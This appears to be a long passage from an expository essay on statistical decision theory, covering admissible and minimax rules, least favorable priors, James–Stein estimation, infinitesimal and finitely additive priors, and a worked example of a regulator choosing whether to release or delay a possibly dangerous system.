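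No single prior has a Bayes risk of 1. To see why, let *m*(*x*) be the probability density of the reading, averaged over a prior. The Bayes estimate after a reading of *x* is then

*x* + *m*′(*x*)/*m*(*x*),

where *m*′ is the slope of *m*. This equals *x* for every reading only if the slope is zero everywhere. The density would then have the same height along the whole line, and the area under it would be infinite, not 1. So under every prior, some other estimate has a lower average risk than the reading. The reading is nevertheless admissible, and Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, cite it as an admissible rule that is not Bayes.

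Statisticians have two older ways of connecting such a rule to a prior. One is to treat it as a limit of Bayes rules, since the Bayes estimate *tX*/(1 + *t*) approaches *X* as *t* grows. The other is to use an *improper prior*, a set of weights with an infinite total. If every point on the line has weight 1, Bayes's formula still gives a normal distribution centered at *x* after a reading of *x*, so the best estimate is *x*. A rule that is best under an improper prior is a *generalized Bayes rule*. According to *Admissibility and Complete Classes* (Robert, 1994), the Bayes rules form a complete class in many problems, but in others one must add the generalized ones.

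The flat improper prior gives even odds between any two intervals of equal length, and the last column of the table approaches these odds. But the prior doesn't assign a probability to either interval. So if someone uses the reading as the estimate, an observer could infer even odds between the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval from 9 to 10, but not how likely the true value is to lie in either.

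### Putting a bound on the mean

Wald avoided this problem by restricting the mean to a finite interval, which he considered a mild restriction. This restores a least favorable prior, but the choice of interval then determines the odds.

Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, showed that if the interval is at most about two standard deviations of the reading wide, the unique minimax estimate is the Bayes rule for a two-point prior. This prior puts probability 1/2 on each end of the interval. For an interval from −*m* to *m*, with *m* and the reading *X* measured in standard deviations, the result holds for *m* up to about 1.0567. The estimate is *m* tanh(*mX*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

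When *m* is 1, a reading of 1 gives an estimate of 0.76 and a reading of 3 gives 0.995. The risk is about 0.45 at the two ends and 0.39 in the middle. The prior puts all its weight on the ends, where the risk is highest, so the average risk under the prior equals the highest risk, as the check for a minimax rule requires. A simpler estimate uses the reading when it falls inside the interval and the nearest end when it does not. *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL* notes that this estimate is inadmissible.

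Someone who believed the least favorable prior for *m* = 1 would be certain that the mean was exactly −1 or 1. Tightening the bound to 0.5 would move all the probability to −0.5 and 0.5. The bound may have been only a cautious guess about what was possible, yet changing it puts the odds on entirely different values.

For somewhat wider intervals, Casella and Strawderman give conditions under which a three-point prior is least favorable. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic (2022), in *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors*, use three-point priors to remove noise from signals. Their method breaks a signal into many coefficients, most of which are close to zero when there is no noise. They fix the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero and let the remaining probability follow any symmetric distribution within the bound. They then choose the rule that minimizes the highest average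 risk over this family of priors. This approach, called Γ-*minimax*, gives the ordinary minimax rule if the family contains every prior and the Bayes rule if it contains only one.

As long as the interval is not too wide, the least favorable prior in the family splits the remaining probability equally between the two ends. If the user puts the chance of a zero coefficient at 1/2, this holds for bounds up to about 2.28. With a bound of 2, the prior puts 1/2 on zero and 1/4 on each of −2 and 2. The user still sets the odds that there is any signal, but the bound determines the odds on its size. Vimalajeewa and Vidakovic estimate the bound partly from the largest observed value, so a single extreme observation can change the odds on size.

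### When another estimate dominates the usual one

Suppose ten instruments each give one reading of a different, possibly unrelated quantity, and the loss is the total squared error. Estimating each quantity by its reading has risk 10 in every state. As before, this is minimax because normal priors with variance *t* for each quantity have a Bayes risk of 10*t*/(1 + *t*), which approaches 10 as *t* grows.

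Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that the usual estimate is nonetheless inadmissible when there are three or more quantities. He and Willard James later found a simple estimate that dominates it. With *d* quantities, and |*X*|² for the sum of the squared readings, their estimate is

(1 − (*d* − 2)/|*X*|²) *X*.

It moves all the readings toward zero by the same proportion, which is larger when the readings are small. (If they are very small, the multiplier can even be negative.) The correction subtracted from the readings is *g* = (*d* − 2)*X*/|*X*|². Expanding the squared error gives three terms:

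1. The usual estimate's risk, which is *d*.
2. The average squared size of the correction, which is (*d* − 2)² times the average of 1/|*X*|².
3. Minus twice the average product of the errors and the correction. A formula known as Stein's lemma shows that the average product equals the average of the correction's total rate of change, which is also (*d* − 2)² times the average of 1/|*X*|².

Adding these together gives a risk of

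*d* − (*d* − 2)² × the average of 1/|*X*|²,

which is below *d* in every state. If all ten true values are zero, the average of 1/|*X*|² is 1/8, so the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2.

| True values | Risk of the usual estimate | Risk of the James–Stein estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are 0 | 10 | 2 |
| All ten are 1 | 10 | About 6.2 |
| All ten are 10 | 10 | About 9.94 |

The total error is smaller, but the error for any one quantity can be larger than before, so someone who cared only about the third instrument would have no reason to use the other nine.

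The James–Stein estimate is also minimax, since its risk never exceeds 10. A minimax rule can therefore be inadmissible even when, like the usual estimate, it is linked to the flat improper prior. Anyone who inferred even odds from the usual estimate would be attributing them to someone using a dominated rule.

Duanmu and Roy's analysis helps to explain why the number of quantities, *d*, matters. Take a normal prior with a very large standard deviation *K*. If some rule dominated the usual estimate, it would have to be better by at least a fixed amount throughout some small region, because risks change smoothly from state to state. The prior probability of that region is roughly proportional to 1/*K*ᵈ, so the rule's advantage in average risk would be at least of that order. But the advantage can't exceed *d*/(1 + *K*²), because the usual estimate's average risk is only that far above the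 lowest possible. With one quantity, 1/*K* is eventually much larger than 1/*K*², so no rule can dominate the usual estimate. With three or more, 1/*K*ᵈ is smaller than 1/*K*² and there is no contradiction. With two, both shrink at the same rate and the comparison is inconclusive, though a finer argument shows that the usual estimate is admissible.

Some other minimax estimates have ordinary supporting priors. William Strawderman found the first ones in 1971, for five or more quantities, as *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures* (2012) recounts. For ten quantities, one of his priors first draws a number λ uniformly between 0 and 1, then draws each true value from a normal distribution centered at zero with variance (1 − λ)/λ. This variance has an even chance of being below 1. The Bayes rule for this prior never has a risk above 10, so it is minimax.

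Strawderman's prior is not least favorable. Its Bayes rule has a risk below 10 in some states, so its Bayes risk is below 10, and a normal prior with a large enough variance has a Bayes risk closer to 10. A minimax rule can therefore be best under an ordinary prior even though no least favorable prior exists. Two statisticians could both choose minimax rules for the ten readings, only one of which is best under an ordinary prior.

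### Priors with infinitesimal or zero weights

*Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the link between admissible rules and priors by using a larger number system from *nonstandard analysis*, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. This system adds *infinitesimals*, such as positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and infinite numbers, such as their reciprocals. The usual laws of arithmetic still hold. A prior can then give every state positive weight, however many states there are, if some of the weights may be infinitesimal.

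Their theorem assumes that mixtures of available rules are also available and that every rule has finite risk in each state, but it does not require the set of states to be compact. Every admissible rule is then Bayes among the ordinary rules under a prior of this kind. The proof begins with finitely many rival rules. Finitely many states are enough to show that no mixture of those rivals dominates the admissible rule, and on those states the finite theorem gives a prior with positive weights. *Saturation*, a property of the larger number system, then gives a single prior that works against all the rivals.

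The 2022 companion article proves a similar result for minimax rules. If mixtures are available, the lowest worst-case risk equals the highest Bayes risk over priors that may use infinitesimals, and some prior attains it. If this value is finite, every minimax rule is Bayes under that prior, apart from an infinitesimal difference in average risk. For the single reading, a normal prior with an infinite variance *K* has a Bayes risk of *K*/(1 + *K*), which is infinitesimally below 1.

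In the guessing game, the prior can put probability 1 on a single infinite number. Any ordinary whole number is smaller, so the decision maker always loses and the Bayes risk is 1, which equals the worst case. This works only because Nature, unlike the decision maker, may choose an infinite number.

*Finitely additive* priors avoid infinitesimals by relaxing a rule of probability. Normally, if the events on a list exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. A finitely additive prior must obey this rule only for finite lists. It can give each whole number a probability of zero and still make it certain that the state is a whole number. Under such a prior, any number named in the guessing game is too small with probability 1.

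David Heath and William Sudderth proved that when losses are bounded and mixtures are available, every admissible rule is Bayes under a finitely additive prior. They had already proved in 1972 that if every rule has a bounded risk function, a finitely additive least favorable prior exists and every minimax rule is Bayes under it. Duanmu and colleagues derive this earlier theorem from their own result. Squared error has no upper limit when the mean can be any number, so neither of Heath and Sudderth's theorems covers the single reading.

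A rule can be Bayes in this sense and still be inadmissible. In the guessing game, every rule has an average risk of 1 under the finitely additive prior, so every rule is Bayes, yet none is admissible. Duanmu and colleagues give a stricter test for problems with bounded risk functions and a compact set of rules. A rule is admissible exactly when, for every state and every tolerance ε, there is a finitely additive prior that gives that state positive weight and under which the rule's average risk exceeds the minimum by at most ε times that weight. The prior can differ from state to state, so the test need not produce one set of odds for the whole problem.

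These priors support only some statements about odds. If states 3 and 5 both have probability zero, the odds between them are undefined, but if state 3 has twice the infinitesimal weight of state 5, the odds are 2 to 1, even though both probabilities are smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. The theorem guarantees only that some suitable prior exists, and several priors with different ratios may support the same rule.

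Under the normal prior with infinite variance, the probability that the mean lies between minus a billion and a billion is infinitesimal. Anyone who held that prior would bet against that range at any ordinary odds, which few people measuring a real quantity would do.

Zero weights can also produce contradictory advice. Suppose two people independently draw whole numbers under a finitely additive prior that gives every number probability zero. If the first number is 7, the second is larger with probability 1, because the finitely many numbers up to 7 have total probability zero. The same holds for any value of the first number, so the second seems certain to be larger. But the same reasoning starting from the second number makes the first seem certain to be larger. Statisticians call this failure *nonconglomerability*, and Duanmu and Roy describe it as one of the drawbacks of abandoning ordinary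 priors.

### Raising the loss from a catastrophe

The regulator's problem has only two states, but the loss from releasing a dangerous system could be far more than 100. If that loss is *M* and the loss from delaying a safe system stays at 20, the minimax lottery's chance of release and the least favorable probability of danger are both 20/(*M* + 20), by the same steps as before.

| Loss from a dangerous release, *M* | Least favorable probability of danger | Lowest worst-case risk with lotteries |
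|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% | 16.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.99% | 19.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 19.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 19.9996 |

As the catastrophe gets worse, the least favorable probability of danger falls toward zero and the minimax lottery approaches plain delay. At *M* = 10,000, delay is a Bayes rule whenever the odds of danger are at least 1 to 500. Someone who saw the regulator delay would therefore learn much less about the odds than when *M* was 100. The objection that minimax regulators must consider disaster likely has little force here, but it has more in a case like Sunstein's ban, where the possible harm is small compared with the benefits the regulator gives up.

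If *M* is infinite, any chance of release makes the risk infinite in the dangerous state. Delay is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk, which is 20, so it is minimax. Delay is also the Bayes rule for any positive probability of danger *p*, with Bayes risk 20(1 − *p*). This risk approaches 20 as *p* approaches 0, but at *p* = 0 release has zero loss and the Bayes risk drops to 0. No prior reaches 20, so there is no least favorable prior. Many priors still support delay, but all they have in common is that they give danger a positive probability.

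If a catastrophe has infinite loss, a lottery that releases the system with probability one in a million has infinite risk when the system is dangerous, just as certain release does. When the system is safe, the lottery has a risk of almost 20 and certain release has none. Certain release therefore dominates the lottery, even though the lottery almost eliminates the chance of catastrophe. Few regulators would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt that the loss should be treated as infinite.

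The problem gets worse if delay could also lead to an infinite loss, perhaps because a less careful developer releases a more dangerous system in the meantime. Every option then has an infinite worst case, so minimax ranks them equally. A prior that gives positive weight to both kinds of catastrophe does not help, because every option's average loss is also infinite.

The 2021 theorem does not cover these cases, because it requires finite risk in every state. But the larger number system offers another way to represent an enormous loss, as an infinite number *M*. The formula 20/(*M* + 20) still gives the probability of danger at which release and delay tie, which is now infinitesimal. Ordinary comparisons also become possible again, since a one-in-a-million chance of losing *M* is a million times better than losing it for certain.

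A least favorable prior can fail to exist even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose a dangerous system can cause a loss of any whole number, however large, while delay still loses 0 if the system is dangerous and 20 if it is safe. Any lottery that might release the system then has an expected loss with no upper limit. Delay is again minimax, and the Bayes risks again approach 20 without reaching it.

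In this version, a supporting prior can offset a lower probability of danger with more severe losses. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the average loss, so the average is infinite and delay is best however small the probability of danger. With a less extreme distribution of losses, delay is best only if danger is more probable. The choice to delay therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the regulator thinks a moderate disaster is fairly likely or an enormous one is barely possible.

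An analyst could restore the least favorable prior by capping the loss at some large *M*. The prior assigns a probability of 20/(*M* + 20) to the worst permitted disaster, the rest to a safe system, and nothing to any milder disaster. The odds of danger are 20 to *M*, so doubling the cap halves them. If the regulator must choose between release and delay without a lottery, minimax recommends delay for every cap above 20, even though the least favorable odds change with the cap.

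## How much a choice reveals about the odds

When the theorem's conditions hold, an admissible choice has at least one supporting prior. An observer can infer odds from the choice by finding what all of its supporting priors have in common. This is sometimes an exact figure, but more often a bound. The result depends on the loss table, the other options, and how much of the future the regulator treats as part of one decision.

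### Bounds and exact odds

If the regulator may use a lottery between release and delay, the choices fall into three groups.

| Choice | Probabilities of danger that support it | Implied odds of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 to 1/6 | At most 1 to 5 |
| Any lottery between release and delay | 1/6 only | Exactly 1 to 5 |
| Always delay | 1/6 to 1 | At least 1 to 5 |

The minimax lottery, which releases with probability 1/6, therefore reveals an exact probability of danger, while plain delay reveals only a bound. The exact probability, which is also 1/6, reveals less about the regulator than it seems to, because lotteries that release 1% or 99% of the time imply the same figure. The figure is the slope of the edge between release and delay, which the loss table fixes regardless of which lottery the regulator chooses.

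Choices that vary by degree can be more informative. Suppose a forecaster must name a number *a* between 0 and 1, and loses (1 − *a*)² if the system is dangerous and *a*² if it is safe. The average loss is lowest when *a* equals the probability of danger, so 0.3 is the best answer only when that probability is 0.3. The lower edge of this risk set is a curve, and each point on it has its own tangent line and prior. But a minimax forecaster would name 1/2 every time, because that makes the loss 1/4 in both states. An observer who mistook this answer for a forecast would conclude that the forecaster thought danger and safety equally likely.

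The observer also needs to know which options the regulator turned down. If the regulator could have used the safety test from the earlier example but delayed without using it, the lower bound rises from 1/6 to 4/9, because acting on the test result would have been better at any probability between 1/21 and 4/9.

Least favorable priors can come in ranges too. Suppose delay has a fixed loss of 20 in both states, while the losses from release stay the same. The Bayes risk is then the smaller of 100*p* and 20. It rises until *p* reaches 1/5 and stays at 20 from there on, so every probability from 1/5 to 1 is least favorable. Delay is the minimax rule even with lotteries available, since any chance of release would raise the expected loss in the dangerous state above 20. A linear program that maximizes the Bayes risk could correctly return any probability in this range. Which one it returns depends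 on the software, so that value is not the only implied probability.

### Estimates that determine their prior

Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, worked out which estimators of a proportion have only one supporting prior. As before, *X* of the *n* sampled items are defective, and the loss is the squared error in estimating the true proportion θ. After *x* defective items, the Bayes estimate is the prior average of θ^(*x* + 1)(1 − θ)^(*n* − *x*) divided by the prior average of θ^*x*(1 − θ)^(*n* − *x*). Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of θ up to *n* + 1, so the estimator depends on the prior only through its first *n* + 1 *moments*, the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^(*n* + 1). Two priors that share these moments give the same estimate after every possible sample.

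Skibinsky and Rukhin consider estimators that are Bayes under some prior that puts weight on values of θ other than 0 and 1. Each such estimator is Bayes under either exactly one prior or uncountably many. If there is only one, it puts all its weight on finitely many values of θ. The next table applies their conditions to samples of three items.

| Estimates after 0, 1, 2 and 3 defective items | Supporting priors |
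|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | Uncountably many, including the uniform prior |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | One, with probability 1/2 on each of about 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65 | None |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | One, with probability 1/9 on 0 and 8/9 on 0.5 |

The first three rows differ only in the estimates after no defective items and after three. As these estimates move toward the middle, the number of supporting priors falls from uncountably many to one to zero. The last row is easier to interpret because anyone using it acts as if the lot is either perfect or half defective. One defective item then shows that the lot is half defective, and further ones don't change the estimate.

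Most sensible estimators resemble the first row. The minimax estimate for a sample of four, (*X* + 1)/6, is Bayes under both the uniform prior and a prior that puts probability 5/18 on about 0.113, 8/18 on 0.5 and 5/18 on about 0.887, because the two priors share their first five moments. The estimate has the same risk in every state, so both priors are least favorable. Both give θ a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. But the probability that fewer than one item in ten is defective is 10% under the uniform prior and zero under the other, so the five estimates, one for each possible count, do not determine the statistician's odds on that question.

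### Losses and probabilities in one product

All of this assumes that the observer knows the losses. Suppose the loss from a dangerous release is 200 and not 100. The threshold for delay falls from 20/120 to 20/220, or 1/11. Someone who sees a regulator delay cannot tell whether the regulator thinks danger fairly likely or thinks it less likely but twice as bad. If *L* is the loss from a dangerous release and *C* the loss from delaying a safe system, delay reveals only that

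*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*.

Without some limit on *L*/*C*, this tells the observer nothing about *p* except that it is not zero.

If a regulator minimizes average loss, watching more of its choices does not reveal its odds unless its losses are known. Any prior can be replaced with another that gives both states positive weight, as long as all the losses in each state are multiplied by the old probability of that state divided by the new one. Every option then has the same average loss as before, so the regulator makes the same choice from every menu. For example, a regulator with a probability of danger of 1/6 and losses of 100 in the dangerous state and 20 in the safe state would make the same choices as one with a probability of 1/11 and losses of about 183 and 18.

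The statistician Herman Rubin reached a similar conclusion in 1987 from axioms about rational choice. According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behavior and made his axioms as weak as he could, but they still implied Bayesian behavior.

1. The starting point is a person's choices from sets of actions, including random mixtures of actions. From any set of one, two or three actions, the person must be able to choose something.
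2. Removing options that the person did not choose leaves the choice unchanged. If chance decides which of several problems the person will face, the person chooses in each as if it were the only one. Two further axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity.
3. These axioms imply that, for each state taken alone, a utility function represents the person's choices. Its zero and its unit of measurement are arbitrary.
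4. A sixth axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, connects the states. (That principle holds that if one act is better whether or not some event happens, it is better overall.) The utility of an act under uncertainty is then a weighted sum of its utilities in the separate states.

The weights in step 4 need not be probabilities. If someone doubles the unit of measurement in the dangerous state, they must change that state's weight to compensate, and the axioms don't favor any particular unit. Rubin observed that a person who is unsure of the state is formally like a group with one member for each state, and we have no general way to compare different people's utility scales. In his view, a person can be fully Bayesian without separating utility from prior, though he noted that one can assume further axioms that do separate them.

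The complete class theorem has the same limitation. Its proof finds one coefficient for each state and rescales the coefficients to add up to one. Calling the results probabilities makes sense only if a loss of 20 in the safe state is as bad as a loss of 20 in the dangerous one. This equivalence is built into the loss table, and the theorem assumes it without proof.

### Attempts to separate them

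Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, illustrates it with health insurance. A person might buy a policy because they think an injury is likely, or because they think it unlikely but would suffer a great deal from it, and the purchase fits both explanations equally well. The problem also affects Savage's theorem, which derives a unique prior from a person's preferences. As *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, the prior is unique only if an outcome that is the same in every state also has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms do not imply this, and no choice could confirm it. Without this assumption, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

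The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the choice. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants people to stop smoking. If smokers find quitting too hard, the government should make nicotine replacements easier to get, but if they believe that only heavy smokers get cancer, it should inform them about the risk. Similarly, new evidence of safety might persuade a regulator who delays because danger seems likely. It would do less to persuade one who thinks danger is very unlikely but would do almost unlimited harm.

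Hypothetical questions can help separate the regulator's probabilities from its losses. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, by Schmeidler and colleagues (1983), assumes that people also have preferences about what they would do if the states had specified probabilities, and that these are consistent with their actual preferences. An interviewer could ask the regulator, "If you knew that one system in eleven was dangerous, which would you choose?" If the regulator is indifferent at that figure, it considers a dangerous release ten times as bad as a needless delay. Choosing to delay in practice then implies that it puts the probability of danger at 1/11 or more. The weakness of this method is that it relies on what the regulator says it would do, because nobody observes it choosing under those conditions.

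Another approach uses cases in which people can influence the state. In a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, Dreze and Rustichini find that observable choices do not identify probabilities in games against Nature, where the person cannot influence the state. They suggest using hypothetical preferences for those games. They also analyze games with *moral hazard*, in which a person can take unobserved steps that affect the outcome, as a homeowner can by being careful with fire. In the basic theory, the regulator's choice does not affect the state, so this approach cannot be used.

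Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) disputes the common views that every model of belief is equally exposed to the problem and that solving it requires influence over the states.

Mononen also thinks that some models are less exposed to this problem, and that the choices of people who do not maximize expected utility can reveal more. Minimax is the simplest case. Suppose a person who cares only about the worse state can buy any amount of insurance. They will buy enough to be equally well off injured or healthy, so their purchase reveals an outcome when injured and an outcome when healthy that they consider equally good.

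The regulator's lottery works in the same way. Suppose an observer does not know *L* or *C* but does know that the regulator follows minimax and releases with probability 1/6. Minimax requires equal expected losses in the two states, so *L*/6 = 5*C*/6, and *L* is five times *C*. The observer learns the ratio of the losses but nothing about how likely danger is. If the regulator was minimizing average loss instead, the observer could infer from the same lottery only that the odds of danger multiplied by *L*/*C* equal 1.

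Mononen proves that in a broad family of models, choices identify utilities and probabilities if the person is uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that affect their preferences. The probabilities can be a set of priors, and for someone who follows minimax, that set contains every prior, so identifying it yields no odds. To establish that the person follows minimax, an observer would also need to see more choices than a single decision to delay.

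### Planning a test changes the least favorable prior

When the regulator decided to run a safety test, the least favorable probability of danger rose from 1/6 to 4/9, even though the test had not yet produced any evidence. 4/9 would therefore be a strange belief, because deciding to test a system is no reason to think it nearly three times as likely to be dangerous.

The least favorable prior of 4/9 makes sense as a description of the decision problem. A prior is least favorable when it makes the regulator's decision hardest, given what the regulator will know by then. The test gives no alarm 20% of the time if the system is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is safe, so the absence of an alarm divides the odds of danger by four. That takes the prior odds of 4 to 5 down to 1 to 5, a probability of 1/6. Release and delay tie at that probability, so the regulator faces the hardest choice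 even after a reassuring result.

The prior has to be even higher when the test is more accurate. In the next table, accuracy is the probability of a correct result, which is the same for dangerous and safe systems.

| Accuracy of the planned test | Least favorable probability of danger | Minimax risk |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17% | 16.67 |
| 80% | 44% | 11.11 |
| 90% | 64% | 7.14 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.96 |

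The regulator in the last row has an almost perfect test, so its expected loss is small in either state, and it is better off than in any other row. Yet the least favorable prior in that row makes danger almost certain, so someone who read it as a belief would wrongly think the regulator was alarmed.

Planning a test can also lower the figure. Suppose a more sensitive test raises an alarm 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is safe. Releasing only when there is no alarm has a risk of 10 in the dangerous state and 12 in the safe one. The minimax rule is to always release when there is no alarm and to release with probability 1/51 when there is one. Its risk is about 11.76 in both states, and the least favorable probability of danger is 2/17, or about 12%.

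Harm that the regulator cannot prevent also affects the least favorable prior. In the problem with no test, suppose that a dangerous system causes an extra loss of 30 whether the regulator releases or delays it. The difference in loss between the two acts is unchanged in each state, so the threshold for delay is still 1/6. But the Bayes risk is now 30*p* higher at each probability of danger *p*, and it peaks at *p* = 1. The least favorable probability of danger therefore rises from 1/6 to 1, although the extra loss doesn't affect the choice of anyone who minimizes average loss.

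Wald treated the design of the experiment as part of the decision problem, and considered this one of the main advances in his book. In his framework, it is natural for the least favorable prior to depend on the design. But this dependence conflicts with the *likelihood principle*, which many statisticians accept. Under this principle, two results from different experiments should lead to the same conclusion if their probabilities in the various states are proportional.

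In the two safety tests, for example, the probabilities of no alarm are 0.2 and 0.8 for the first test and 0.1 and 0.4 for the second. They are in the same proportion, so the absence of an alarm is equally strong evidence in both cases. Yet when there is no alarm, the minimax regulator releases with probability 5/9 after the first test and with certainty after the second.

Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that Bayes rules respect the principle and calls anyone who violates it "either illogical or obtuse". The proof assumes the same prior for both experiments. Both minimax rules here are Bayes rules, but for different priors, 4/9 and 2/17, so the proof does not apply to the pair. A defender of minimax could answer that the regulator was choosing a plan for the whole experiment, and that each plan was chosen from a different set of alternatives. That answer is consistent,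 but it means giving up the idea that a single prior accounts for both decisions.

### Applying minimax again after the test

The minimax plan for the first test is to delay after an alarm and otherwise release with probability 5/9. Suppose the regulator instead sees the test result first and then applies minimax to the remaining decision. Both states are still possible, the losses are unchanged, and minimax uses no prior that the result could update. The regulator therefore faces the original problem and releases with probability 1/6, whatever the result.

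This amounts to ignoring the test. Ignoring it has a risk of 16.67 in both states, compared with 11.11 for the plan, so the plan dominates. A regulator who expected to behave this way would pay nothing for the test.

The trouble is that solving the problem again looks like an improvement after either result.

| | Worst expected loss after an alarm | Worst expected loss after no alarm | Risk in each state before the test |
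|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | 20 | 55.6 | 11.11 |
| Apply minimax again | 16.67 | 16.67 | 16.67 |

The plan does badly only when the test raises an alarm for a safe system or misses a dangerous one. Any given system is either safe or dangerous, so only one of these errors is possible for it. If the system is dangerous, the plan loses nothing in the 80% of cases with an alarm and an average of 55.6 in the other 20%, for an overall average of 11.11. The regulator who starts again guards against the safe state after an alarm and the dangerous state after no alarm, and so gives up the benefit of the test.

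Someone with a fixed prior does not have this problem. A plan's average loss under a prior is a sum with one term for each possible observation. The act chosen after an alarm affects only the term for an alarm, so minimizing each term separately minimizes the total. Rougier presents as a theorem that choosing the act with the lowest average loss after seeing the data gives the same result as choosing the best plan in advance. This requires the prior to be the same for every observation.

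The regulator who applies minimax twice fails that condition. Releasing with probability 1/6 is best on average only if the probability of danger is then 1/6. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four, so to reach 1/6 after an alarm, the regulator must have started at 1/21. To reach 1/6 after no alarm, the regulator must have started at 4/9. An observer who saw only one test result would find a prior that supports the regulator's behavior, but no single prior supports the behavior after both results.

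The regulator could avoid the loss by *resolute choice*, making a plan in advance and keeping to it. This gives up *separability*, the principle that a person should judge the rest of a decision without regard to what might have happened earlier. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) argues that people can give it up and still have practical ways to find a plan. It treats the plan as a compromise between a person's successive selves and proposes several procedures for reaching one, but leaves open whether these give more plausible compromises than others. It concludes that neither theory nor practice requires advisers to limit themselves to expected utility.

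A resolute regulator has to remember the plan as well as the prior. A regulator who starts at 4/9 and sees no alarm updates to 1/6, where release, delay and every lottery between them are equally good. Updating the prior therefore permits the planned release probability of 5/9 but does not single it out. To recover the prior from this lottery, an observer would also have to know that the regulator was following an earlier plan and had not started over.

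### Two decisions about the same system

The same conflict can arise between separate decisions. Suppose the regulator must also decide whether to prepare for an emergency. The losses below add to those from release or delay, and do not depend on which of the two options the regulator chooses.

| Act | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 20 | 0 |
| Preparation | 0 | 100 |

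This is the first problem with the states reversed. The minimax lottery assigns probability 1/6 to preparing and has a risk of 16.67 in both states. The least favorable probability of danger is 5/6, since 20 × 5/6 = 100 × 1/6.

If the regulator solves the two problems separately, the total risk is 33.3 in each state. Delaying without preparation loses only 20 in each state. That loss comes entirely from the lack of preparation if the system is dangerous, and entirely from the delay if it is safe. The separate solutions carry 13.3 more risk than necessary because the regulator protects each decision against a different worst case.

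No single prior supports the pair of lotteries, because the first requires a probability of danger of exactly 1/6 and the second requires exactly 5/6. The combined choice of delay and no preparation is best on average at every probability from 1/6 to 5/6. All of these priors are also least favorable for the combined problem, because the lowest average loss at each is 20(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 20. So the implied probability of danger can be 1/6, 5/6 or anything in between, depending on how the regulator groups the decisions.

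Lotteries cause the loss in this example. A regulator who could not randomize would choose delay in the first problem and no preparation in the second, arriving at the better combination without noticing the connection. With lotteries, an agency that handles releases and another that handles emergencies could make the mistake together even if each correctly applied minimax to its own table.

The example also shows that a minimax regulator breaks Rubin's axiom, which requires treating the two problems independently. Wechsler reports that Rubin called it the "nature isn't against you" axiom, and a minimax regulator plans as if nature were an opponent. Suppose a fair coin will decide which problem the regulator faces, and the regulator must say in advance what to do in each. The minimax plan is to delay in one and not prepare in the other, which has a risk of 10 in both states. Treating each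 problem as the only one leads to the two lotteries and a risk of 16.67.

An observer who sees several decisions should therefore look for a single prior that supports them all. Delay requires the probability of the dangerous state to be at least 1/6, the lack of preparation requires it to be at most 5/6, and further decisions about the same system may narrow this range or leave it empty. If the range is empty, the decisions do not minimize average loss under any one prior with those losses. Even a narrow range depends on the loss tables. If every loss in the dangerous state were doubled in both tables, the same two choices would imply a probability between 1/11 and 5/7.

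## Whether the prior behind a choice is a belief

An observer who knows the loss table can say that a regulator who delays has implicit odds of danger of at least 1 to 5. This could mean that the regulator thinks danger is at least that likely, or would bet on danger at those odds. Or it could mean only that some prior of 1/6 or more leads to the same act, which would be true even if the regulator had decided to delay by tossing a coin. The complete class theorem establishes only the last interpretation. Some Bayesians use it to argue for a stronger one, and their critics reply that the prior only describes the choice.

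### What Wald took a prior to be

Wald wrote that in many statistical problems the existence of a prior "cannot be postulated", and that where a prior does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. This suggests he thought of a prior as a fact about how states arise, such as the share of a factory's lots that are bad, rather than as the experimenter's own opinion, which the experimenter would usually know. On this view, a prior that makes a minimax rule best need not match the actual share of bad lots or the statistician's beliefs about it.

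Some of the priors in Wald's book are only notation. He identifies each state with the prior that gives it probability one, so that a rule's risk in a state is a special case of its average risk. Using such a prior does not imply a belief that the state is certain.

Wald defended minimax cautiously. He conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since the experimenter does not know Nature's choice. This argument is weak, because not knowing the state gives no more reason to expect the worst than the best. He also argued that a minimax strategy is safe even if the opponent learns it. That matters more against attackers who study the regulator's policy than against a state that was settled before the regulator started work.

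A prior can describe a rule that someone chose for other reasons, as in one of Wald's examples. A statistician must decide which of two distributions produced some data, and loses 1 for a wrong answer. A Bayes rule accepts the second distribution when the data are more than *c* times as probable under it as under the first, where *c* is the prior odds in favor of the first. The rules for all values of *c* from zero upward form a complete class.

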